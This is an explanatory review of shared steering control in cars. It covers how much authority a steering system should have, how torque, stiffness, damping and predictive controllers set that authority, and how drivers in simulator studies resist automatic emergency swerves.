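# System Authority in Shared Steering Control: Driver Safety, Acceptability and Comfort

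## What it means for a driver and a system to share the steering

In shared steering control, a driver and an automated system steer a car together, usually by both applying torque (turning force) to one steering wheel. The system's torque comes from a motor on the steering column. The driver feels it through the rim and can follow or resist it. Researchers first tried the idea mainly for lane keeping, and later for emergency swerves.

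The main design decision is how much authority to give the system, meaning how much control it has over where the car goes. Authority runs from none, which is ordinary manual driving, to full, where the driver's steering has no effect. A system with more authority can steer the car round an obstacle that the driver has not noticed, but it can also startle or annoy the driver and is harder to correct when it is wrong.

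### One second at 90 km/h

A car travelling at 90 km/h reaches a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead in one second. Braking alone won't prevent a collision, because a hard stop on dry asphalt, at about 8 m/s², takes 25² / (2 × 8), or roughly 39 metres. The car has to go around the obstacle, and according to *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, a swerve begun 0.6 seconds before a frontal collision is too late even on a dry road. That leaves about 0.4 seconds to notice the obstacle, pick a side and begin to turn.

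*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises an older survey of field tests, simulator experiments and accident records. The survey found that drivers in emergencies tend to brake and are reluctant to steer, although steering, with or without braking, is the better way to miss the obstacle. A system that is already tracking the obstacle could start the turn sooner, which raises the question of who should turn the wheel.

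In a swerve, the driver could steer alone. Or the system could add a light nudge towards the free side, which a driver who disagreed could overcome almost without noticing. It could pull strongly enough that a driver who disagreed would have to steer hard against it. Finally, it could take over the front wheels completely until the swerve ends.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, treat these answers as points on one scale. There is a gap between the steering wheel's angle and the angle the system has calculated to be best. For the same gap, a designer can set the guiding force anywhere from zero, which is manual driving, to so large that the result is equivalent to full automation. Abbink and colleagues call the position on this scale the "level of haptic authority" (haptic means felt through touch).

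Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, express authority as a number from 0 to 1 and compare it to everyday situations. A rider can hold a horse on a tight rein or a loose one. A parent teaching a child to cycle keeps a hand on the bicycle, leaves most of the balancing to the child, and takes a firmer hold when the child wobbles. They draw a design rule from the parent and child, which is that the system should help in proportion to the danger, and gently enough that the driver doesn't reject it. The rule suits a slow drift out of lane better than the obstacle at 25 metres, where the danger goes from nothing to extreme before a gradual increase in help can begin.

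### Sharing control and trading it

When a driver and a system share the steering, both steer at the same time. In their 1978 work on undersea robots, the roboticists Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control, in which "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is". An aircraft autopilot is a familiar example of traded control. The pilot hands over, supervises, and takes the controls back when something goes wrong.

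*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) gives a narrower definition, under which control is shared only if human and machine act continuously and together on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. This rules out a lane departure warning, which informs the driver but does not steer, and stability control that works faster than any human could. Strictly speaking, it also rules out both ends of the authority scale, where only one party steers.

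The one-second emergency doesn't fit this definition neatly. A driver who sees the obstacle in time can swerve round it unaided, so the task meets the definition in principle, but many drivers can't do it with 0.4 seconds to spare. Strong steering help in an emergency is therefore close to the limit of what counts as sharing, and some designs exceed it.

Abbink and colleagues (2018) prefer trading control to sharing it where the machine can recognise every situation that needs a human and announce it early enough for the human to get back into the task, because the human can safely attend to something else in the meantime. Sharing is useful where conditions change quickly and unexpectedly. When an obstacle is a second away, the car has no time to hand control back to the driver, but a driver whose hands are already on the moving wheel doesn't need a handover.

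### Torque, and what it feels like

Experiments report the system's strength as a torque in newton-metres (N·m). Dividing that torque by the radius of the wheel gives the force at the driver's hands, which is easier to picture. On a wheel with a radius of about 0.19 m, 3 N·m comes to about 16 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a 1.6 kg bag hung from one side of the wheel, and 12 N·m comes to about 63 N, or 6.4 kg. A driver steering with one hand carries the whole load with that hand instead of splitting it between two.

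| Where the torque comes from | Torque (N·m) | Force at the rim (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping help in earlier studies | 2 to 4 | 11 to 21 |
| Help in critical manoeuvres in earlier studies | 5 to nearly 10 | 26 to 53 |
| "Gentle" emergency help | 3 | 16 |
| "Intermediate" emergency help | 6 | 32 |
| "Aggressive" emergency help | 12 | 63 |

These figures come from *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (2024), a simulator study in which a car travelling at 90 km/h meets a motorcycle in its own lane. The three strengths in the last rows are the maximum torques the study compared. The gentle and intermediate levels were designed to let the driver override the system by steering hard enough against it, while the aggressive level was designed to overpower the driver.

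The wheel responds to the sum of the torques on it. If the system pushes right with 3 N·m and the driver pushes left with 5 N·m, the wheel turns left under a net torque of 2 N·m, leaving aside forces from the road. This opposition is called a torque conflict. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, detect one from inside the car by multiplying each party's torque by the car's sideways speed. A positive product means that the party is pushing in the direction of the car's sideways motion, and a negative product means that it is resisting that motion. If the driver's product is positive and the system's is negative, the driver is leading and the system is resisting.

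A system's authority depends on its maximum torque, its stiffness, and whether the driver can override it. Stiffness is how quickly the torque builds up as the steering wheel moves away from the system's angle. In an ordinary car, a mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and Marcano and colleagues point out that a driver who applies enough force can override the system. With decoupled steering, the steering wheel no longer sets the front wheels' angle by itself, so the system can keep control however hard the driver pushes.

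### The motorised wheel of 2005

Much of this goes back to a small experiment at the University of Michigan. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) attached a motor to the steering wheel of a simple driving simulator. The motor acted like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle that would return the car to the middle of the road. The driver could yield to the pull or override it with slightly more effort. They compared the system to a co-pilot with a hand on the wheel who can see the road but not certain obstacles.

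The spring was deliberately weak. It had a stiffness of 1.2 N·m per radian and a maximum torque of 0.82 N·m, reached at about 39 degrees. On a wheel with a 0.19 m radius, that maximum would be a force of a little over 4 N at the rim.

Eleven people steered with one hand along a winding road at a fixed 15 mph (24 km/h). They had to follow the centre line and avoid obstacles on it. The system had no information about the obstacles and would have hit every one on its own. Between obstacles, drivers strayed 30% less from the line with the system's help, but they hit 2.8% of the obstacles, compared with 0.57% without help. With 30 obstacles in each of eleven drives, that is about nine collisions compared with two, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

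The same people then drove with the screen blank except for one-second glimpses that they could call up with a key. The help cut their demand for glimpses by 29%, but the share of obstacles they hit rose from 1.8% to 6.4%. In the last pair of drives, they also had to say which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone. They answered 18 milliseconds faster with help, and collisions rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

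Griffiths and Gillespie saw the extra collisions as a natural consequence of a system that follows a path but cannot detect obstacles on it, though they called these results somewhat inconclusive. They proposed a car that senses the obstacle and either switches the help off with a warning or plans a path around the obstacle and helps the driver follow it. Later experiments tested the second option, emergency steering help.

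They also described the main problem the field has worked on since. If the spring is too stiff, the driver may struggle to overpower it, and if it is too weak, a gust of wind will push the car off line whenever the system is steering alone. Abbink, Mulder and Boer reviewed the user studies of systems with fixed authority and found none that explained its choice of force levels. For years, designers seem to have usually set them by trial and error.

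### How experiments score safety

These experiments measure safety mostly by counting events. In the motorcycle study, a crash is any contact between the vehicles, and a near miss is a gap of less than 0.2 m, a threshold based on the size of a car's mirrors. Leaving the road also counts as a failure, because swerving off the road to avoid a collision is not safe either. Each event gets one label, with crashes taking priority over near misses, and near misses over road departures. The percentage of "safe" outcomes therefore depends on these definitions, and moving the near-miss threshold would change it even if everyone drove the same way.

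Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction, calculated as the distance divided by the closing speed. For a car doing 25 m/s, it is one second when a stationary obstacle is 25 metres ahead or when an oncoming vehicle at the same speed is 50 metres away. Experimenters usually record the lowest value in each event, and a higher minimum means a wider safety margin. Some treat vehicles as points when calculating it and others as circles, while the motorcycle study used rectangles and predicted their movement two seconds ahead, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

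### What drivers think of it

Researchers usually measure drivers' opinions with a questionnaire that Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard published in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics* (1997). Drivers rate the system on nine five-point scales, each running between two opposite words. The usefulness score is the average of five scales, including useful–useless and assisting–worthless. The satisfaction score is the average of the other four, including pleasant–unpleasant and nice–annoying. Both scores run from −2 to +2. A driver whom the system has just abruptly steered away from a collision might give it +1.2 for usefulness and −1 for satisfaction.

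Real differences tend to be smaller than that. In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, shared control scored 1.12 overall and a Level 2 system scored 0.73. Level 2 is the standard label for a car that steers and keeps its speed while the driver supervises.

The scale is less well tested than its popularity suggests. *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement* (Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues, 2021) covers 128 studies that used it. Only 28 reported how consistently its items measured the same thing, and in those the consistency was good. Ten analyses checked whether answers fall into two groups, usefulness and satisfaction, and only two found the original grouping. This is a problem here because the most interesting judgement of strong steering, that it is useful but unpleasant, depends on usefulness and satisfaction being separate.

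Workload has its own questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes it as still the default way to ask people how hard a task was. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. In the full procedure in NASA's manual, they then compare these six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose the item in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. If a driver chooses physical demand every time and rates it at 80, it adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to an overall score out of 100.

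Workload, acceptability and comfort overlap, but one can improve while another gets worse. Workload is the effort that driving takes. Acceptability is how useful and satisfying drivers rate a system, and whether they would keep it switched on. Comfort is how pleasant or intrusive the steering feels while the system acts. It has no standard questionnaire, so experimenters write their own questions or infer it from the satisfaction score. Steady lane-keeping help can lower workload and still irritate a driver who likes to cut corners. A hard pull away from a collision is almost by definition uncomfortable, but the driver may be glad of it.

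Many papers use "acceptance" where others use "acceptability". Vlassenroot, Brookhuis and colleagues (2010), in *Towards defining a unified concept for the acceptability of Intelligent Transport Systems*, define acceptability as a judgement people make before using a device and acceptance as their attitude afterwards. In simulator studies of strong steering, drivers generally rate it minutes after feeling it, often several times in one session. A car buyer would be judging a pull on the wheel that they had never felt and might not feel for years.

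## How a controller is given more or less authority

A shared steering system chooses a path, calculates the steering angle that the path requires, and converts the difference between that angle and the actual one into a torque on the wheel. Designers can change the system's authority at several points in this calculation, and the point they choose affects both how hard the wheel pulls and how it feels.

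### From a path to a torque

The controller in *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* calculates two paths at once, one for ordinary driving and one along the right-hand border of the lane. If it predicts that the car will come within a threshold distance of a motorcycle in the next 1.5 seconds, it switches to the path along the border.

The wanted angle is the steering-wheel angle that would keep the car on the path. In a steady curve, it depends mostly on geometry. Marcano Sandoval (2022), in *Shared Control Strategies for Automated Vehicles*, modelled a car with 3.05 m between its axles and a steering wheel that turns 8.77 times as far as the front wheels. If the tyres didn't slip, turning the steering wheel 20 degrees would turn the front wheels about 2.3 degrees and put the car on a circle of about 77 m radius. Following that circle at 90 km/h takes a sideways acceleration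 of about 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of grip on a dry road, so a 20-degree gap between the wanted and actual angles is large for that car.

The simplest way to turn the gap into a torque is the spring of the 2005 Michigan experiment:

T = K × (wanted angle − actual angle)

The motor's torque is the stiffness K, in newton-metres per radian, multiplied by the gap between the controller's target steering angle and the actual one. For a gap of 20 degrees, or 0.35 radians, the motor applies about 2.1 N·m with K = 6 N·m/rad and about 6.3 N·m with K = 18 N·m/rad. At the rim of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, these torques produce forces of 11 N, which a driver would feel as a nudge, and 33 N, which would feel like a firm pull.

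When a car turns, the tyres also push the steering wheel back towards straight ahead. Marcano Sandoval approximates this as another spring with a stiffness of 2 to 5 N·m/rad. For example, at 4 N·m/rad, if the wanted angle is 20 degrees and the driver lets go, the wheel stops where the motor and the tyres balance, at about 12 degrees with K = 6 and about 16 degrees with K = 18. A system that works purely as a spring therefore never reaches its wanted angle in a bend.

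A system's authority also depends on how strongly the driver resists it. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) models the driver's arms as a spring and damper pulling the wheel towards the angle the driver intends. If the arms have a stiffness of 6 N·m/rad and hold the wheel straight, a system with the same stiffness (K = 6) and a target of 20 degrees turns the wheel 10 degrees, ignoring the tyres. A system with K = 18 turns it 15 degrees. Drivers can stiffen their arms by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing their muscles, so the same K gives a system less authority over a braced driver than over a relaxed one.

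### Weight, stiffness, cap and decoupling

One way to adjust authority is to multiply the system's torque by a weight between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the motor makes the same movements with half the torque. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) uses weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for its manual, normal and strong conditions. For a pure spring, halving the weight is the same as halving K. If the controller has other components, the weight scales them too, while K changes only the spring. Because the weight scales everything together, it is convenient for fading a system in and out.

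If the designer raises the stiffness K instead, the driver feels something like a groove around the target angle, with sides that get steeper as K increases. Stiffness alone does not limit the force. With K = 18, a driver steering 40 degrees away from the target angle has to overcome 12.6 N·m, more than the "aggressive" help in the motorcycle study.

A cap on the torque prevents this. The system can be stiff near its target angle, but once the torque reaches the cap, it stays there however far the driver turns the wheel. With K = 18 and a cap of 3 N·m, the torque stops rising when the wheel is just under 10 degrees from the target. The driver feels firm resistance at first and then a constant push.

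| System setting | Torque at a 5° gap (N·m) | At 20° | At 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 6 N·m/rad | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| K = 18 N·m/rad | 1.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| K = 18, weight 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| K = 18, cap 3 N·m | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At a gap of 20 degrees, the weighted and capped systems are almost indistinguishable. At 40 degrees, the driver needs twice as much torque to overcome the weighted system as the capped one. Abbink and colleagues note in a 2011 article that design guidelines commonly recommend that the human keep final authority. Of these settings, only a cap guarantees this at every steering angle, provided the designer sets it below the torque drivers can apply in a hurry.

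A system can also take authority by cancelling the driver's torque. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator system that teaches people to drive on a race track, with an assistance level from 0 to 100. The motor's torque is a weighted sum of three parts: one steers towards the wanted angle, one imitates the feel of the road, and one is equal and opposite to the driver's torque. At level 100, the driver's torque ideally has no effect. As the level falls to 60, the cancelling part fades out, but the system can still complete the track alone if the driver barely disturbs the wheel. Below 60 the steering part weakens too, and at 0 only the road feel remains.

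In that system the steering wheel still sets the direction of the car. With decoupled steering, a computer can set it instead. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier design in which the final steering command is a weighted sum of the driver's and the system's. If the driver holds the wheel straight and the system commands 20 degrees with a weight of 0.75, the front wheels turn as they normally would for a 15-degree turn of the steering wheel. The driver can change this only by turning the wheel, and at a weight of 1 even that has no effect. Designers can decide separately whether the steering wheel turns with the front wheels, resists slightly or stays still while the car swerves.

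### Why a stiff wheel needs more damping

A heavy wheel on a spring swings back and forth past its resting point. Damping, a resistance that grows with the wheel's speed, stops the swinging. The damping ratio is b / (2√(JK)), where b is the damping, J is the wheel's rotational inertia (its resistance to changes in speed) and K is the stiffness of the spring. At a ratio of 1 or more, the wheel returns without overshooting, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the longer the wheel swings.

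Marcano Sandoval gives the simulator's steering wheel an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and a damping of 0.65 N·m·s/rad. With a stiffness K of 6, the damping ratio is 0.42, and if the driver lets go 20 degrees from the wanted angle, the wheel overshoots by roughly 5 degrees. With K = 18, the ratio falls to 0.24 and the overshoot grows to roughly 9 degrees. These figures leave out the tyres and the movement of the car, but they show how the wheel can steer the car past the path, so that the system has to steer it back. The damping ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of K, so three times the stiffness needs √3, or about 1.7, times the damping to restore the original ratio.

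Marcano Sandoval tested this with one driver, who repeatedly overtook another car while the controller steered to keep the car in its lane. The added stiffness increased in steps from 0 to 20 N·m/rad. With fixed damping, the wheel became unstable at the higher settings when the driver let go. When damping increased according to the formula, the wheel remained stable at every setting, but the torque the driver needed rose from just over 5 N·m to almost 10 N·m.

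The extra damping makes the wheel feel heavy, and it slows a driver who is turning quickly in the right direction as much as one turning in the wrong direction. Marcano Sandoval therefore revised the formula to use the least damping that would keep the wheel stable, which reduced the damping by about 25% on average.

### Support without stiffness

A system that pulls harder whenever the driver departs from its path will annoy a driver who prefers a different path. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to avoid this by separating decisions that older controllers mixed together. The architecture that van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017) set out in *Four design choices for haptic shared control* has four settings:

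1. The reference path is the path that the system helps the driver follow. It should be one that drivers find natural, which usually isn't the centre line, because many people cut corners.
2. The strength of feedback sets how much torque the system applies when the car's position or heading departs from that path.
3. The level of support sets how much of the torque needed for the coming curve the system supplies in advance, whether or not the car has strayed.
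4. The level of authority sets the stiffness of the wheel around the wanted angle.

Support acts before an error occurs, while feedback can act only afterwards. According to Ghys (2020), in *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, drivers experience feedback as punishing.

Support shifts the angle at which the steering wheel rests, while stiffness determines how hard it is to turn the wheel away from that angle. Both add system torque, but they differ in effect when the driver wants a different angle from the system. Suppose a bend needs 20 degrees of steering, and the wheel pulls back towards the centre with 4 N·m/rad. Without help, the driver has to hold about 1.4 N·m. Full support supplies that torque, so the wheel rests at 20 degrees by itself. A driver who prefers 25 degrees needs to add only 0.35 N·m, the same extra torque as without help.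 If the system also adds a stiffness of 18 N·m/rad around the 20-degree position, the wheel still rests there, but moving it to 25 degrees takes about 1.9 N·m, more than steering the whole bend unaided.

Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, were the first to build a controller on this plan. They recorded sixteen people driving round a series of curves without help and fitted a model to their average path to use as the reference. The same people then drove with the new controller and with an older one that only gave feedback, measured from the centre line a little way ahead. With the new controller, torque conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent and drivers applied 3.2 times less torque. Both controllers left the wheel at its ordinary stiffness, so lower stiffness can't explain the improvement. Drivers' ratings of usefulness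 and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two.

Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, varied the settings one at a time in a computer simulation of a driver and a controller taking a curve. Raising support from 0.4 to 1, the full steering torque, cut the average conflict from 0.062 to 0.013 N·m. Tripling the stiffness of the wheel at full support raised conflict to 0.091 N·m and briefly took the car off the road. Conflict was almost as high at ordinary stiffness, 0.083 to 0.090 N·m, when either the simulated driver or the system cut the corner sharply while the other ran wide.

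The absolute numbers are tiny and shouldn't be taken as predictions. The simulated driver's arms didn't adapt to the stiffer wheel, as real arms would. Huijsing also scaled the system's torque by 0.63 and the driver's by 0.37 before adding them, whereas on a mechanical steering column the two add without scaling.

The four settings are also not fully independent for the driver. In a driving experiment reported in *Haptic Guidance, Interaction Between the Guidance Model and Tuning*, Van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2015) found that changing the rule that produced the guidance made the system's authority seem to drivers to have changed. A designer who personalises the path may therefore have to readjust the strength afterwards.

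All of this work concerns curves, where the driver wants to go round the bend and the system steers the same way. In an evasive manoeuvre, the driver may not have seen the obstacle and may still want to go straight. Support then pushes towards a path the driver doesn't intend to take, which creates a conflict just as a spring would. The advantage of support over a spring is that its opposing torque doesn't grow as the driver steers further from that path.

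### A controller that plans ahead

The controller in the motorcycle study grew out of Marcano Sandoval's thesis. It calculates its torque using model predictive control rather than a spring formula. It uses a mathematical model of the car, the road and the steering wheel to predict what would happen over the next 1.5 seconds, in 30 steps, for different sequences of motor torque. It selects the sequence with the lowest total penalty, applies the first torque in that sequence, and then starts again with new measurements. In Marcano Sandoval's tests, each calculation took less than two of the 10 milliseconds available.

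In simplified notation, the cost given in *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* is, for each step:

w₁(X − X₀)² + w₂(Y − Y₀)² + w₃(h − h₀)² + w₄(q − q₀)² + w₅T² + w₆D²

X and Y are the car's position, h is its heading and q is its yaw rate, or how fast it rotates. The subscript 0 marks the value on the reference path. T is the motor torque and D is the change in torque the controller commands. The first three terms keep the car on the path, the yaw-rate term helps prevent skidding, and the torque terms make the help smoother and more comfortable. Because the terms are squared, one large error is penalized more than several small ones.

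The weights in the cost function set how heavily errors and torque are penalised. In the final version in the thesis, they are 50 for position and heading, 100 for yaw rate, 0.01 for torque and 0.1 for the change in torque. Being one metre off the path therefore adds 50 to the cost function at each step, while holding 12 N·m adds about 1.4. If only the cost function limited it, the controller would use a great deal of torque to correct a small error.

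The controller has hard limits on the torque, on D, and on the car's yaw rate and predicted distance from the centre of the lane. The last two limits are there to stop the swerve from taking the car off the road.

To change the authority, Marcano Sandoval could have altered the weights, but that can make the controller behave unpredictably. An early version added a separate spring torque on top of the calculated one. The drawback was that the limits then applied to only part of the total torque. The final version puts a multiplier, λ, inside the model:

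rate of change of motor torque = λ × D

A larger λ gives the controller more torque for the same D. Because the cost function penalises D, strong corrections then incur a smaller penalty, and the wheel becomes stiffer around the path. The limit on D applies before D is multiplied by λ, so a larger λ also lets the torque build up faster.

λ has no units, which makes it hard to choose. Marcano Sandoval therefore placed the car 2 m from the centre of the lane at different values of λ, recorded the largest torque and fitted a straight line to the results. A designer can then pick a maximum torque in newton-metres and calculate λ from it. In the motorcycle study, λ = 2.4 × maximum torque − 6.3 for maximums of 3 N·m or more. The damping follows from λ as well, as 0.65 × √((λ + 1) / 2).

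| Maximum torque (N·m) | λ | Damping (N·m·s/rad) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 22.5 | 2.23 |

The controller doesn't need much authority when nobody opposes it. In simulated driving at 80 km/h with no hands on the wheel, Marcano Sandoval found that the car was on average 4.9 cm from the path with a torque limit of 3 N·m and 0.9 cm with a limit of 12 N·m. Either would be accurate enough to keep a car in its lane. The higher settings matter when a driver holds the wheel still or pushes the other way.

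Setting everything through one number is convenient, but it combines effects that drivers might judge differently. Going from 3 to 12 N·m raises the cap fourfold, stiffens the wheel, and multiplies the damping by about 3.5. A driver turning the wheel at 2 radians per second, about a third of a turn per second, would feel a drag of about 4.5 N·m at the highest setting and 1.3 N·m at the lowest, even when the steering exactly matches the system's target. If drivers dislike the strongest setting in an experiment with this controller, the cause could be the pull, the stiffness or the drag.

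## What drivers do when the wheel starts to turn by itself

When the steering wheel begins to turn by itself, many drivers hold it still or turn it back, even if the system is steering away from a real obstacle. On an ordinary steering column, this resistance directly weakens the swerve. Drivers tend to reinforce automatic braking instead. Most press the pedal too when a car begins to brake by itself in an emergency, so quickly that partial automatic braking has generally worked as well as full braking. Sieber (2018) describes both patterns in *Nutzergerechte Auslegung von Ausweichassistenz*, a German thesis on swerving assistance.

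### Why the arms resist

A system that is tracking an obstacle can start the turn almost at once, and an early start helps. In one of Sieber's experiments, each of 62 drivers was travelling at 50 km/h without steering help when a dummy car slid into the lane. Those who could see it about 0.4 seconds earlier passed it with 0.89 m to spare on average, compared with 0.42 m for the others.

The driver still has to notice the obstacle, recognise the danger and choose a way past it. Until then the driver is trying to go straight, so a wheel that turns by itself feels like a fault to correct. Sieber points out that drivers have years of practice at correcting this. Crosswinds, potholes and changes in the slope of the road all pull at the wheel, and the right response is to stop it moving immediately.

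Reflexes may add to this resistance. When a person is startled, their fingers clench, elbows bend and shoulders rise, which holds the wheel near its center. Hard braking also throws the body forward, and the driver braces against the wheel. Sieber considers the cause unsettled and notes that drivers often resist unconsciously.

Even if the driver pushes in neither direction, clenching reduces how far the system turns the wheel. In the previous section's example, a system with a stiffness of 18 N·m/rad turned the wheel 15 degrees towards a 20-degree target. If the driver clenches and the arms stiffen from 6 to 18 N·m/rad, the same system turns it only 10 degrees. Against the clenched arms, a system with a stiffness of 6 N·m/rad would turn it 5 degrees. This fits the finding of Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering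 Interventions*, that drivers hit more obstacles with a system of about that stiffness than with one three times as stiff.

Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015), in *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, measured when drivers resist the wheel. In simulated city traffic, obstacles suddenly appeared from the side of the road. The drivers damped the steering between 200 and 600 milliseconds, apparently counted from the start of the torque. All the versions of steering assistance reduced collisions, but stronger torque did not reduce them significantly further. Stronger or longer torque also made cars overshoot more often. A plausible explanation is that the extra torque has little effect while the drivers' arms are resisting and is still acting when they stop.

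### Six drivers and four weights

Iwano, Raksincharoensak and Nagai, in *A Study on Shared Control between the Driver and an Active Steering* (2014), tracked the resistance through a whole swerve. Six people drove a simulator at a constant 60 km/h on a straight two-lane road with several hiding places along its left side. An obstacle darted out from one of them less than 2 seconds (33 m) ahead of the car, and the system started steering towards the other lane at the same instant.

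The experimenters had told the drivers to steer into that lane without braking and stay there, so the driver and the system had the same target lane before the emergency began. Each person drove the scenario four times, with the system's torque multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The experimenters did not tell them that the weight was changing.

The controller takes a point some distance ahead of the car and measures how far it is to the side of the intended course. It converts that gap into the yaw rate that the car should have:

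wanted yaw rate = (4V / L²) × gap

V is the car's speed and L is the distance to the point ahead. The factor of 4 comes from setting the damping ratio of the car's path to 1, so that the car doesn't overshoot the new lane. For example, if L is 30 m and the gap is 3.3 m, a car at 60 km/h should rotate at about 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees, per second.

The controller then calculates the torque that would hold the wheel in a steady turn at that rate and multiplies it by the weight. It adds no stiffness around a target wheel angle, so any conflict came from this torque alone. The torque was also moderate, since the paper's graphs end at 5 N·m in each direction. Even at full weight, it was probably gentler than the "intermediate" help in the motorcycle study.

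Iwano and colleagues scored each run over 20 seconds. They calculated path error by squaring the distance between the car and its intended course and summing the squares over time. They calculated the driver's effort from torque in the same way, so 4 N·m held for one second counts as much as 2 N·m held for four.

The average path error in the swerve fell as the weight rose, and the drivers' results became more alike. Drivers worked less hard with help than without it, but harder at full weight than at half weight.

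The torque recordings show that the extra work came from drivers pushing against the system when it began the swerve. They did so for less than a second, apparently to keep the car going straight until they were ready to steer. At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 17 m in a second, about half the distance to the obstacle.

A lane change also needs a turn in the opposite direction, to straighten the car in its new lane. Drivers resisted this turn as well, for about 2 seconds. At full weight they were still resisting after the car had finished changing lanes, and Iwano and colleagues infer that they were trying to hold the wheel still while it turned by itself. Surprise is a less convincing explanation here, because by then the drivers had seen the obstacle and wanted to be in the lane they were entering. They may have disagreed with the system about when and how sharply to straighten the car.

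### Reading the handling plots

To judge the car's handling, Iwano and colleagues plotted the car's yaw rate against each driver's torque, at weights of 0.5 and 1. Each point is one moment of the swerve, and the whole swerve traces a loop.

The car rotates in the direction the driver is pushing in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plot, and against the driver's push in the other two. More of the loops lay in these mismatched quarters at full weight than at half weight. Iwano and colleagues took this as a sign of worse handling and recommended a weight of 0.5.

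A car takes a moment to respond to its steering wheel, so part of the loop can fall in the mismatched quarters even when the driver steers alone. Iwano and colleagues did not plot the loops for weights of 0 and 0.25, which would have shown how much mismatch is normal. They also call the steering feel at full weight unsatisfactory, but they base this on the plots, not on drivers' ratings.

Six drivers are enough to show that the conflict happens and roughly when, especially since each of them drove with every weight, but a group that small can easily miss uncommon reactions. If one driver in ten wrenched the wheel back, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six did so (0.9⁶ = 0.53).

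The experiment also can't show which weight is best, since nobody drove with a weight between 0.5 and 1, and 0.7 might have been better. Iwano and colleagues report no significance tests. They don't give the order of the four runs either, so practice could explain some of the differences. Their drivers knew they would have to steer, so they were better prepared than most drivers on a real road.

### Drivers who were not expecting it

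In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015) at the German Aerospace Center tested 40 drivers in a simulator who did not know that the car could steer by itself. The drivers faced an unavoidable collision, and the system steered to make it less severe. About half of them braked. Most either gripped the wheel hard or steered against the system, and afterwards very few were aware that it had steered at all. Fricke and colleagues compare the reaction to an automatic steering reflex.

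The same people then repeated the drive after being told to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly more of them did so. Drivers can evidently suppress the reaction to some extent, although these drivers had already been through the emergency once.

Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* (2013), measured how many collisions this behaviour causes. They divided another 40 drivers into four groups of ten. At 100 km/h, a vehicle suddenly appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, and the car had to move at least 1.85 m sideways to miss it. In three of the groups, the system began to steer when the vehicle was 1.4 seconds away, and two of these groups also received a warning 0.7 seconds before the steering began. Because low torque had hardly any effect in the project's earlier experiments, they set the maximum at 9.9 N·m,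 or about 52 N at the rim of a wheel with a 0.19 m radius.

| Help | Drivers who avoided the collision | Average sideways movement (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 0.19 |
| Steering only | 3 of 10 | 1.52 |
| Two short tugs on the wheel, then steering | 5 of 10 | 1.83 |
| A beep, then steering | 4 of 10 | 1.52 |

Even with a pull that strong, 18 of the 30 assisted drivers collided. Hesse and colleagues report that some of them steered against the system or held the wheel so firmly that the swerve failed.

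Fricke and colleagues suggest telling drivers shortly before the system steers, and the tugs and the beep were attempts to do this. Groups of ten are too small to show whether either warning reduced collisions compared with steering alone. An earlier warning might work better, but Hesse and colleagues could not test one because it would have given drivers time to avoid the vehicle themselves.

These drivers had no distracting task during the emergency, and the vehicle had been in view for 0.7 seconds when the wheel began to turn, so they can't have resisted only because they failed to see the danger. The drivers without help moved only 19 cm sideways on average, and Hesse and colleagues say that such drivers try to avoid the collision by braking. A driver who has decided to brake in a straight line has good reason to keep the wheel where it is.

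### Distracted drivers

Drivers who are looking away might resist even more. *Automatic Emergency Steering with Distracted Drivers* (2015) compared steering without assistance to three versions of automatic steering, each of which moved the car only slightly sideways. The results suggested that the type of feedback and the means of turning the car made a difference. Sieber gives a detailed report of an experiment with a very similar design.

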